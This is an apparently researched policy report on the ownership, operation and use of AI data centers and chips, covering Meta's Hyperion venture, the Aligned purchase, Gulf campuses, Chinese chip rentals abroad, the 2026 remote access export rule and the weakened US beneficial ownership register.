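Most of these parties can interrupt a data center's work, but only those who run the machines can secretly give computing power to someone else, and they are also best placed to copy model weights. A landlord's technicians can enter the building and might tamper with equipment, but a tenant can lock its server rooms and encrypt its data. The main risk from a foreign landlord is therefore interrupted service, while a foreign operator of the machines could also steal secrets.

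### Hyperion in Louisiana

Meta is building Hyperion, a campus for training AI models, in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* gives the campus's planned capacity as 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. In October 2025, Meta announced that a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a New York investment firm, would own the campus (Meta, 2025). The venture's $27 billion budget covers the buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and network connections.

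| Layer | Who holds it at Hyperion |
|---|---|
| Land and buildings | The joint venture, 80 percent Blue Owl funds and 20 percent Meta |
| Power | Entergy, the regional electricity company |
| Chips | Apparently Meta, since the venture's budget does not include them |
| Building operator | Meta |
| Tenant and computing operator | Meta |
| Lenders | PIMCO, BlackRock and other bond investors |

Meta owns only a fifth of the venture but has nearly all the control over the computing. The Blue Owl funds own four-fifths and depend on Meta for the rent. The announcement does not name the limited partners who invest through those funds. A few weeks earlier, Blue Owl had agreed with Qatar's state fund to build up a data center business of more than $3 billion, but neither company has linked that money to Hyperion. If a foreign state had money in the Blue Owl funds, it would receive a share of Meta's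 rent but little else unless it had special rights.

The venture also keeps the debt off Meta's books. A vehicle called Beignet issued the bonds, and BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them, according to Fortune's *Meta’s $27 billion bet* (2025). Under US accounting rules, a company must include such a venture's debts in its own accounts if it is the "primary beneficiary", which roughly means that it directs the activities that matter most to the venture's finances and bears a significant part of the gains or losses. Meta decided that it was not the primary beneficiary. Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026) reports that Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, marked that judgment for special attention.

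Meta builds, manages and occupies the Hyperion campus but has concluded that it doesn't have to include the campus in its consolidated assets. That conclusion could be correct even though nobody else decides what the computers do, because the accounting test concerns the venture's finances. An investigator who looked for Hyperion in Meta's consolidated assets would get the wrong idea of who runs it.

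Meta's first leases last only four years, so investors needed some protection in case it left. Meta gave them a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up part of the loss if the campus is worth too little when a lease ends. Meta (2026) gives fuller figures for a similar venture in El Paso, Texas, in which BlackRock funds own 80 percent. The guaranteed value there starts at about $13 billion and falls over time. If Meta left while it was still $13 billion and the campus was worth $9 billion, Meta would owe at most

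13 − 9 = $4 billion.

The El Paso venture is borrowing $12.5 billion against development costs of about $14 billion. Its lenders therefore have much more money at stake than its owners, and they could decide who gets the campus after a default. CRE Daily's *Data Center Capital Markets Under Senate Scrutiny* reports that four Democratic senators asked the Treasury to examine such vehicles because they worried that a collapse in AI lending could hurt the wider economy.

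### The purchase of Aligned Data Centers

Foreign state funds now own part of one of the largest data center companies in the United States. Aligned, a Texas company with 51 campuses in the United States and Latin America, announced that three buyers completed their purchase of all its shares on July 21, 2026 (Aligned Data Centers, 2026). The buyers were MGX, the Abu Dhabi firm that also has stakes in three AI developers; Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), which belongs to BlackRock; and the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), an investment group that the other two buyers helped found.

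The deal valued Aligned at about $40 billion, but the buyers paid less than that for the shares because the figure is an enterprise value, which is the value of a company's shares plus its net debt. If Aligned had $15 billion of net debt, for instance, its shares would have cost $25 billion.

At least three foreign states have money in the deal or in the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP). Aligned Data Centers' *AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX, and BlackRock’s Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP)* (2025) names most of the investors.

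| Investor | State behind it | Known role |
|---|---|---|
| MGX | Abu Dhabi | Direct buyer and AIP founder; its chief executive is AIP's vice chairman |
| Kuwait Investment Authority | Kuwait | Anchor investor in AIP |
| Temasek | Singapore | Anchor investor in AIP |
| BlackRock and GIP | None | GIP is a direct buyer; both founded AIP, and BlackRock's chief executive chairs it |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | None | AIP founders |
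| xAI | None | Joined AIP later |

The buyers have not published how they divided the shares. MGX has two routes into Aligned, so its total stake could be larger than its direct one. Suppose it bought 20 percent itself and AIP bought 50 percent, with MGX supplying a tenth of AIP's money. MGX's economic share would be

0.20 + (0.50 × 0.10) = 0.25, or 25 percent.

Kuwait may also have a second route. The law firm Milbank (2026) advised Wren House, the Kuwaiti fund's infrastructure arm, on the purchase. An ordinary limited partner does not usually need its own lawyers for a fund's purchase, so Wren House may have invested directly or negotiated its own terms.

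The governance rights are also private, so the public does not know whether MGX can choose directors or veto the budget. Data Center Frontier's *BlackRock-Led Consortium to Acquire Aligned Data Centers* (2025) noted when the deal was announced that the buyers had yet to disclose a clear framework for ownership and governance. Nine months later, the buyers announced only that Aligned would keep its managers, its Dallas headquarters and its "operational independence". That offers limited reassurance, because owners can normally replace managers.

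Data Center Frontier expected CFIUS to review the purchase of Aligned Data Centers, but the outcome is not public. BNamericas' *Brazil greenlights US$40bn Aligned Data Centers deal* (2026) reported Brazil's approval in January. The buyers had made the purchase conditional on regulatory approvals, and closing a $40 billion deal without CFIUS clearance would have been very risky. CFIUS therefore probably cleared the purchase, perhaps with conditions, though the completed sale does not prove it.

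Aligned already had foreign owners before the sale. The main sellers were funds managed by Macquarie, an Australian group. Abu Dhabi's Mubadala had also invested in the company in 2023. Mubadala helped set up MGX, so the sale may have enlarged an existing Abu Dhabi interest.

Aligned rents most of its space to large cloud companies, which run their own machines, so owning part of a building would not by itself let MGX read a tenant's files. A more realistic concern is how Aligned allocates space when it is scarce. Some of AIP's members may also rent from Aligned. If xAI and a rival wanted the same building, an owner with a stake in xAI would have a reason to favor xAI. The same concern would apply to an American owner, and MGX's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic also give it reasons to keep those developers supplied.

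MGX is still seeking acquisitions. Warner (2026) reported in *MGX looks for data center assets in the Asia Pacific* that the company was looking for data center assets in the region in September 2026.

### MGX and SoftBank in Stargate

Stargate is OpenAI's program for building data centers. OpenAI announced it in January 2025 as a new company that would invest up to $500 billion in the United States over four years. The first equity investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX. SoftBank took responsibility for financing and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, became chairman. The National (2025) reported that by October, MGX's chief executive was describing Stargate as an initiative.

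That description fits the sites better, because they do not all have the same owner. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, the buildings belong to a joint venture between the developer Crusoe and investment funds, including Blue Owl's. Oracle leases the buildings and supplies the chips, and OpenAI uses the computing power. An investor in Stargate does not necessarily own a given Stargate data center. MGX and SoftBank, for example, are not among the reported owners of the Abilene buildings.

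SoftBank has a more direct role in Milam County, Texas, where its subsidiary SB Energy is developing a site for OpenAI. SoftBank and OpenAI each agreed in January 2026 to invest $500 million in SB Energy. SoftBank has also agreed to buy DigitalBridge, an investment firm with a stake in the data center developer Vantage, which is building Stargate sites in Texas and Wisconsin. The National lists Vantage among the businesses MGX has backed. SoftBank and MGX could both end up as part-owners of Stargate buildings under another company's name, depending on which Vantage companies each has invested in.

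MGX's share of Stargate and its rights in the venture are not public. Like any investor, MGX would have the most influence while a project still needed money. Once a building is finished and leased, OpenAI's contract to use the machines protects OpenAI from a minority owner's demands.

### Project companies and secrecy toward towns

Developers often deal with local governments through a company they set up for a single project. In July 2024, commissioners in Richland Parish approved billions of dollars in tax breaks for Laidley LLC, a Delaware-registered company, according to Moneywise's *Meta got a $3.3 billion tax break*. Laidley was Meta's shell company for its Hyperion data center, which Meta did not announce until December.

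Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, personally signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) with Laidley. WRKF's *Gov. Jeff Landry personally signed an NDA with Meta* (2026) reports that it covered "proposed terms", prices and financial information, and that even the agreement's existence was secret. Reporters obtained a copy with the company's name blacked out through a public records request.

This was common in Louisiana. The same reporters found at least 54 NDAs that elected officials there had signed (Michigan Public, *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*, 2026). When a Shreveport resident asked her mayor and state legislators about a rumored data center, none answered, because all had signed NDAs (Type Investigations, *A muzzle on elected officials*, 2026). Residents of the town of Boyce learned of a $3.6 billion project when the deal was nearly done (Hawkins,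 *In Louisiana, NDAs covered up a data center deal*, 2026).

Companies have ordinary reasons for this secrecy. A landowner who knows the buyer is Meta will ask for more money, and a competitor may try to secure the same power supply. Companies and officials also say NDAs let them negotiate freely. David Cuillier, who directs a freedom of information project at the University of Florida, objects that developers gain an advantage by controlling what each community knows. A parish cannot easily bargain over a tax break if it doesn't know what the same company has offered elsewhere.

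The tenant can also be secret. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis describes two planned data centers in Nevada, with a combined capacity of up to 400 megawatts, and identifies their tenant only as "a confidential investment-grade entity". From this description, the public can infer that the tenant is probably able to pay its rent, but not what its nationality is.

A local official may be unable to tell a hidden foreign owner from a hidden domestic one. Suppose two Delaware companies apply to build in the same county. Meta owns one, and an investor in Shanghai owns the other through a company in the British Virgin Islands. Both have a registered agent in Delaware, an American lawyer and an NDA for the official to sign. Delaware does not require an owner's name to form such a company, and a county clerk has no power to demand records from the British Virgin Islands.

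Officials who sign an NDA may learn who the developer is even if the public does not, but they learn only what the developer chooses to tell them. They could insist on proof of ownership before granting a tax break, though a poor county that wants the investment may be reluctant to ask. The county's decision matters because CFIUS generally cannot review new construction, so a local permit may be the only government approval a foreign owner needs.

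Some of these cases become easier to tell apart over time. Meta eventually wanted credit for its jobs and investment, so it announced the project. An investor that only wants to own the building and collect rent may never have a reason to identify itself.

### Who runs data centers outside the United States

Many governments want data centers on their own soil so that foreigners cannot control their data and computing power. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried to find out who operates data centers outside the United States and asked whether foreign operators undermine that aim. The United States and China both have laws that can make their companies hand over data wherever they store it.

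The researchers used the AI search tool Perplexity to look for "sovereign compute projects" in 193 countries, ran ordinary searches where it found nothing clear, and checked the entries by hand. They collected 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

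| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| US company | 18 percent | 48 percent |
| Chinese company | 8 percent | 5 percent |
| Domestic company | 10 percent | 11 percent |
| Other foreign company | 12 percent | About 0 percent |
| Not identified | 53 percent | 36 percent |

US companies ran relatively few projects, but they ran many of the most expensive ones. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, US companies ran 56 percent by value.

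The US share by value would be 48 percent if none of the unidentified operators were American and 84 percent if all of them were. Some of the projects were only planned and may not have chosen an operator yet. The researchers also treat investment as a measure of computing power, although the same sum can buy more land and labor in one country than in another.

The paper states that foreign companies operated about 53 percent of the value, a figure that adds the US and Chinese shares together. But the Chinese share includes projects that Chinese companies operate in China, so the true foreign share of the identified projects is somewhat lower. The sample also probably misses sensitive, undisclosed Chinese projects.

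The researchers then estimate how much of the world's computing power the US government could reach through its law. They start with an outside estimate that 54 percent of capacity is in the United States and add the US-run share of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76, or 76 percent.

This figure is rough because the 54 percent comes from a count of hyperscale data centers, the very large sites of cloud and internet companies, while the 48 percent comes from a much more varied sample. The figure also measures legal reach, which is weaker than control. If the US government ordered an American operator in Abu Dhabi to switch off a customer, the operator might face a conflicting order from the UAE, whose police could enter the building.

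The study's data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the United States agreed to the largest Gulf projects. Those projects test whether a government can keep control of chips in another country by deciding who runs them.

### G42, Humain and the Gulf campuses

G42, the Abu Dhabi company that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, has not published a full list of its shareholders. Its known investors include Mubadala, Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake. Humain's ownership is simpler, since it belongs to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. In October 2025, the fund and the state oil company Aramco signed a preliminary agreement for Aramco to take a significant minority stake in Humain, which would leave the Saudi state in control.

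G42 once had close commercial ties to China. It used equipment from Huawei and owned shares in ByteDance, TikTok's parent. In January 2024, the US House committee on competition with China asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42, alleging links to Chinese military companies. G42 denied the allegations. It had already begun to remove Chinese hardware, and a month later its chief executive told the *Financial Times* that the company's investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings.

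Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The companies also signed a binding security agreement that they had worked out with the US and UAE governments. Its text is not public. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could seek damages from G42 in a London arbitration court if G42 broke its commitments. That gives G42 a financial reason to comply, but damages would not recover technology that had already reached China.

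In May 2025, the US and the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department attached three main terms:

- G42 would build the campus, but American companies would operate the data centers and sell the cloud services.
- The UAE would bring its security rules closer to those of the United States and guard against diversion of American technology.
- The UAE would build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those on the campus.

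The last term connects the Gulf campuses to purchases such as Aligned, because American chip policy now encourages Emirati investment in US data centers. But buying existing sites might not satisfy the term unless the new owner also paid for expansion. Aligned's buyers committed another $5 billion for growth when they closed the deal.

The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt data center. G42 is building it through its data center subsidiary, Khazna, in which MGX and Silver Lake hold shares. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, and SoftBank, Nvidia and Cisco are also partners. If the partners keep to this plan, the Emirati side will hold the land and buildings, and the American side will decide who uses the machines. G42 could still cut off access to the site, but it could not easily redirect the computing power without the operators noticing.

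American licensing at first followed the same division. Microsoft received licenses in September 2025, and in October the Commerce Department approved Nvidia exports for American companies' projects in the UAE, but not for G42 itself. Licenses issued in November went further and let G42 and Humain buy their own chips, subject to security and reporting requirements, which meant Washington had begun to rely on the two companies' promises.

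Humain also plans to build a data center of more than 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia for xAI. Humain owns a small stake in SpaceX, xAI's parent, so it would be both xAI's landlord and an indirect part-owner. A shortage of power or space would probably hurt xAI more than losing the goodwill of such a small shareholder.

Senate Democrats, including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, sent the administration a letter urging it to reconsider the Gulf chip deals. Their *Trump's Middle East Chip Deals Are the 'Art Of The Steal'*, which describes the letter, warns that China could steal the technology. Supporters argue that the Gulf states would otherwise buy from Huawei and that American operators can watch over the chips. The second argument is reasonable for Stargate UAE but not conclusive for the chips G42 buys itself, because an operator that works for G42 has less freedom to turn away a customer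 G42 wants. Export licenses are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether G42's own staff may run those chips or who has to approve the people who use them.

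## Foreign users of AI chips behind intermediaries

A company can train the same AI model on rented chips as on chips it owns, and it keeps the model when the rental contract ends. A government that wants to stop a rival from building powerful models therefore has to know who uses the chips, which a data center's ownership records do not show.

### Renting chips in a third country

A Chinese company cannot avoid the US ban on exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips by having a subsidiary in Singapore buy them. The license requirement covers subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, wherever the subsidiaries operate. BIS confirmed this in guidance of May 31, 2026, according to the legal note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).

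American rules long treated renting differently. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules, and it took the same position in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore get the use of banned chips in four steps:

1. A data center company in Malaysia, with no Chinese parent, buys Nvidia servers.
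2. It installs them in Malaysia.
3. The Chinese developer rents the servers and sends its data and training program to them over the internet.
4. It downloads the finished model's weights.

Only the first step involved shipping a chip, and the buyer was Malaysian. Shortly before the rules changed, the investor Stephen Wu said in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) that "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it."

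The *Wall Street Journal* described a deal of this kind in November 2025. Aivres, an American server maker, sold 32 racks of Nvidia servers, containing 2,304 chips in all, to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat's customer for the servers was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. Lawyers told the newspaper that the arrangement was legal as long as INF Tech did not use the chips to help the Chinese military.

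Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, is a better-known user. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in summer 2026 that the company had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August BIS was mapping how Chinese developers legally rent such chips abroad, and connects the review to the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

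### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, is a harder case. US officials suspect that some of its chips went to China, which would be smuggling. But renting chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers would generally have been lawful at the time.

Megaspeed grew out of the foreign arm of 7Road, a Chinese video game company, according to 정 (2026), *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나*, a Korean summary of a *Financial Times* investigation based on company filings and interviews with about a dozen people. The investigation also connected Megaspeed to a second Chinese game company, Century Huatong. Alice Huang, the Chinese businesswoman who led Megaspeed, is reportedly married to Kang Wei, an early investor in Century Huatong. This connection does not make Century Huatong an owner of Megaspeed, and the source of the money for Megaspeed's servers is not publicly established.

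In the year from December 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, imported goods with a declared value of $4.6 billion from Aivres, about 46 times what Indosat had spent. Aivres is an affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States put on the Entity List in March 2023. The listing did not cover Aivres, and the suspended Affiliates Rule would not cover it either, because that rule applies only to foreign companies.

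The *Financial Times*' informants said that many of the chips ended up in China, where they sold for several times the normal price. The informants named a Century Huatong subsidiary as a major distributor and said that a senior figure in Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate under US sanctions, had helped move the chips. Prince Group denies any part in smuggling. The import records support this account only as far as Malaysia and don't show where the goods went next.

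In late 2024, BIS found advanced chips still in their boxes at a Megaspeed site in Malaysia and took this as a sign that they might be bound for China, though boxed chips can also be waiting for a building to be finished. Most of the $4.6 billion in imports came after that visit.

정 reports that Nvidia asks large buyers for at least three years of company records and evidence that most of their executives and owners are not Chinese citizens. A new business can meet the first condition by taking over an older company. If the second condition counts owners rather than shares, a firm with two Singaporean owners holding 5 percent each and one Chinese owner holding 90 percent would pass. In October 2025, Nvidia told reporters it had looked into Megaspeed and found no reason to believe anyone had diverted its products. It now says it put Megaspeed and its affiliates on a blocked list in 2025.

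Singapore's government began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025, partly over possible "false declarations in relation to the purchase of servers", according to Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026). The government identified Alice Huang as the company's former chief executive, its former chairperson and one of its "key controllers". The authorities questioned her and withheld her passport. They suspected she had given inaccurate information to play down her role, but concluded they had too little evidence of a crime. So even a government that could question her and demand documents had trouble establishing her role at the company.

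Megaspeed says that Alice Huang left on August 30, 2025, that its business is lawful, and that no verifiable evidence supports the media's claims. It has hired outside lawyers to investigate. The National's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left last year as it launches internal investigation* (2026) reports that the company is at the center of a US export control inquiry. The smuggling allegation remains unproven.

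The case reached Nvidia's leadership in November 2026, when reports of a relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led to his resignation. Nvidia had reinstated him by December 4, according to *Nvidia investigations highlight why critical tech firms must focus on compliance* (Prickett, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not care whether Alice Huang was a spy, but wanted to know whether Nvidia had "a culture of compliance". The Treasury has asked the company to explain its chip sales to China.

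### The rule on remote access

Since November 19, 2026, renting a large number of advanced chips to a Chinese company has required a US license, even if the chips never enter China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The scandal may have sped up the rule, but BIS was already studying the problem in August. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

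The text, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), puts the duty to get a license on different parties at different times:

- An exporter needs one before shipping chips if it has "knowledge" that a data center will use them to supply significant computing power to a Chinese company.
- The data center's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs one if the data center takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived.
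- A data center that already had such a customer must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. The second duty applies even to an owner who had no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS will decide each application on its merits, so the rule is not a complete ban.

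The license test depends on the headquarters of the customer or its ultimate parent, not on an ownership percentage. However, the rule also requires data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in China (which here includes Hong Kong) or the other places it covers. A provider therefore has to check whether, for example, a wealthy individual in Beijing holds a stake in a customer's Cayman parent, although her stake alone would not trigger the license requirement. Finding her might lead the provider to discover that people in Beijing actually run the company.

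Computing power is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

989 × 16 = about 15,800,

and the threshold is equal to

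12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100 chips.

Indosat's newer chips have a TPP of roughly 40,000 each, so about 300 of them would reach the threshold. All 2,304 have a combined TPP of about 92 million, nearly eight times the threshold. If INF Tech still rents them, the arrangement now needs a license.

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, gives an idea of what a customer could do just below the threshold. The Chinese developer reported that training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 made for China. With 760 chips, that would take

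2,800,000 ÷ 760 ÷ 24 = about 150 days.

So under the rule, a patient customer can still train a model of that size without a license, but cannot keep up with the largest developers.

A customer might also try to split its rental among several data centers. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites networked to work as a unified whole. That should catch most attempts to train one model across several sites, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. It is less likely to catch a company that serves users by running copies of a finished model at separate sites, because the copies don't need to communicate. The law firm urges companies to comment on how totals are calculated for the threshold. Comments are open until January 19, 2027.

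The license requirement has an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that users of an online store or social network see. BIS considers them less dangerous. But the same chips can train a language model when they aren't ranking videos. To rely on the exception, a provider would have to know what its customer's programs do, which is harder than learning where the customer has its headquarters.

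The rule separately requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the seller files certain reports. *For Compliance Teams* (Kenyon, 2026) cites a CBS News report that Nvidia sells its most advanced chips to companies that are nominally American-owned but under Chinese control. Such a company might appear to qualify for the exemption if it concealed its real parent.

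BIS also made claims in the rule about whether past rentals to Chinese companies were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". Providers that relied on the agency's earlier advice therefore cannot be sure their old contracts are safe.

### Anthropic's ownership test

Anthropic, which rents out access to its models rather than to chips, adopted a percentage test more than a year earlier. In September 2025 it barred companies that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in regions where it does not sell, such as China. The ban applies wherever the customer operates. Anthropic said that some Chinese groups had been using its services through subsidiaries registered elsewhere, and that Chinese law could compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. An executive told the *Financial Times* that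 the policy would cost the company the low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

The 50 percent test is one part of a broader ban on customers controlled, through their ownership, from an unsupported region. A customer can pass the test and still fall under the ban.

| Customer in Singapore | November 2026 chip rule | Anthropic's sales rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned by a Beijing company | Covered | Barred |
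| Two unrelated Beijing companies own 30 percent each | Unclear, because neither is plainly the parent | Barred if Anthropic adds the stakes together |
| A Cayman parent, headquartered there, whose only shareholder lives in Beijing | Outside the headquarters test, but the provider has to look into the shareholder | Outside the 50 percent test, but possibly under Chinese control |

Neither test works if the customer lies. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models and train their own models on the answers. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, few enough for many of them to pass for ordinary users. Anthropic found them through their behavior rather than ownership records.

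### Identity checks on cloud customers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, defined much as in the Corporate Transparency Act. The companies would also have had to record customers' addresses, payment methods and IP addresses, and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. They would have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

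The department took comments until April 29, 2024, but had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office the following January. On his first day back, President Trump revoked the 2023 order that called for the reporting of AI training. He left in place the order on identity checks, which he had signed in January 2021, but the proposal appears never to have become law.

BIS has since imposed narrower checks as a license condition for certain chip exports, through a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026). The company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" procedures to keep barred parties from using them remotely. The license applicant must also list remote users who are located in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

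The new remote access rule depends on exports or on transfers within a foreign country, so it does not seem to cover a data center in Virginia whose chips never left the United States, even if a Chinese company rents them all. The 2024 proposal would have filled this gap by requiring the American provider to record who owned that customer.

### Cost, false statements and displacement

The cost of identity checks depends mostly on how many customers they cover. At an illustrative price of $2.50 an hour per chip, a customer that rents 760 H100s all year pays

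760 × $2.50 × 8,760 = about $16.6 million.

A $50,000 investigation would add about 0.3 percent to that bill. The 2024 proposal would have covered every foreign customer, including a student who rents a small server for $10 a month. Even a few dollars' worth of paperwork would be a large cost for that student, with almost no benefit to security. The new rule's threshold avoids most of this waste.

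False statements are harder to deal with. A Chinese developer can have a front company in Singapore sign the contract and provide a plausible ownership chart. The rule covers indirect access, but the provider has to discover it. Payment records, login locations and the size of the customer's business can all reveal it. A company with five employees and no products that rents 2,000 chips is probably acting for someone else. Providers have a financial reason not to look closely at such a customer, although Morales writes that Nvidia has warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales (2026), in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

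Nvidia has also reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). This rule is easier to check than who owns each customer, but it does little to limit Chinese users. A provider with $1 billion in revenue could still earn $490 million from them, enough to rent about 22,000 H100s for a year at the same illustrative price. A Chinese developer behind a Singaporean front company would also count as a customer from outside China.

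Critics of strict checks warn that customers will move elsewhere. This was a strong objection to the 2024 proposal, because a customer who disliked an American cloud company's questions could have rented the same Nvidia chips from a Malaysian one. The remote access rule applies based on the chips rather than the provider's nationality, so customers can no longer avoid the checks by switching providers unless the new one ignores the rule. BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

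Chinese developers can still use smuggled chips or Chinese ones. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had built a model with thousands of chips that smugglers had taken apart abroad and brought into China. Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched" and said it had seen no evidence of it. Jensen Huang has long argued that export controls encourage China to develop rival chips. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told AFP that Nvidia's chips still make advanced work faster and easier but "are no longer the only path".

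US policy on chip sales also reduces the benefit of the checks. Kenyon reports that the US government approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Nvidia's newest chips remain off limits, so stopping rentals still denies Chinese developers the best hardware, though not computing power in general.

The risk that checks will drive users toward smuggled chips is a better reason to grant some licenses than to drop the checks. A provider can log how a known tenant uses rented chips and cut off its access, but nobody outside China can do that once the chips are in a Chinese data center. BIS could license rentals to identified Chinese companies for limited purposes and keep the strictest scrutiny for customers who will not reveal who they are working for. This would require inspectors as well as paperwork, because the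 clearest early warning at Megaspeed came from officials who visited the building and saw the boxes.

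## Company ownership registers and their exemptions

Exporters, cloud providers and CFIUS rely heavily on what a company tells them about its own owners. Officials can compare that account with a beneficial ownership register, a government database of the people who own or control companies. The United States opened one in 2024, but the Treasury has since exempted more than 99 percent of the companies that were meant to file.

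### How a register works

An ordinary company register records that a company exists, where to send it legal papers and sometimes who its directors are. A beneficial ownership register adds the people who own or control the company, as reported by the company itself. Under the original US rules, a company had to report each beneficial owner's name, date of birth, home address and passport or driver's license number, with a picture of the document. It had 30 days to report any change, and lying could lead to a fine or prison.

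Countries differ over who checks these reports and who may read them. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, runs the US register, and the law did not require it to verify what companies filed. The register is closed to the public. Under the law, federal agencies may search it for national security and law enforcement work, state and local police may search it with a court's permission, and banks may search it with their customer's consent. Britain lets anyone search its register online for free.

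### The Corporate Transparency Act

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, and companies began reporting on January 1, 2024. About 6 million of an expected 32 million companies had reported by that autumn, according to Open Ownership's *Comment on the United States Corporate Transparency Act interim final rule 2025* (2025), a submission to FinCEN from a nonprofit that helps governments build registers. Meanwhile, small business groups were challenging the law in court.

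In March 2025, FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still have to report, and they report only their foreign owners. FinCEN expected about 20,000 such companies in the first year. Its 2022 rule would have covered 32,556,929, according to GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress. The share still covered is therefore

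20,000 ÷ 32,556,929 = about 0.06 percent,

which bears out the critics' figure of more than 99 percent exempt.

The Treasury made the change permanent in August 2026. In the department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Secretary Scott Bessent says the change removes a burden on "millions of law-abiding business owners without compromising our national security". The Treasury has also argued that foreign shell companies are the greater danger and that investigators can get ownership information from banks.

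This reasoning is weak because the rule depends on where a company was formed, not on who owns it. A foreigner can form a US company in much the same way as an American can. A Hong Kong company that registers to do business in Texas has to report its Chinese owner, but a new company that the same owner forms in Texas does not have to report anything.

FinCEN also plans to delete the information it holds on anyone it reasonably believes is a US person. It would apparently keep reports that name foreigners who own or control American companies, but nobody has to update them. It is unclear whether the deletion has begun, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

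Courts have so far upheld the Act itself. In December 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that it was a valid regulation of economic activity, according to WICPA's *Corporate Transparency Act, source of BOI reporting mandate, held constitutional* (2025). MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges on the first day of its 2026 term. Opponents have also asked Congress to repeal the law, and a House committee was due to consider a repeal bill, according to Leddy's *Group Urges Supreme Court to Hear Corporate Transparency Act Case*.

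On October 27, 2026, a coalition of 21 attorneys general led by Oregon's sued to overturn the exemption, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (Nguyen, 2026). They also asked the court to stop the deletion while the case proceeds.

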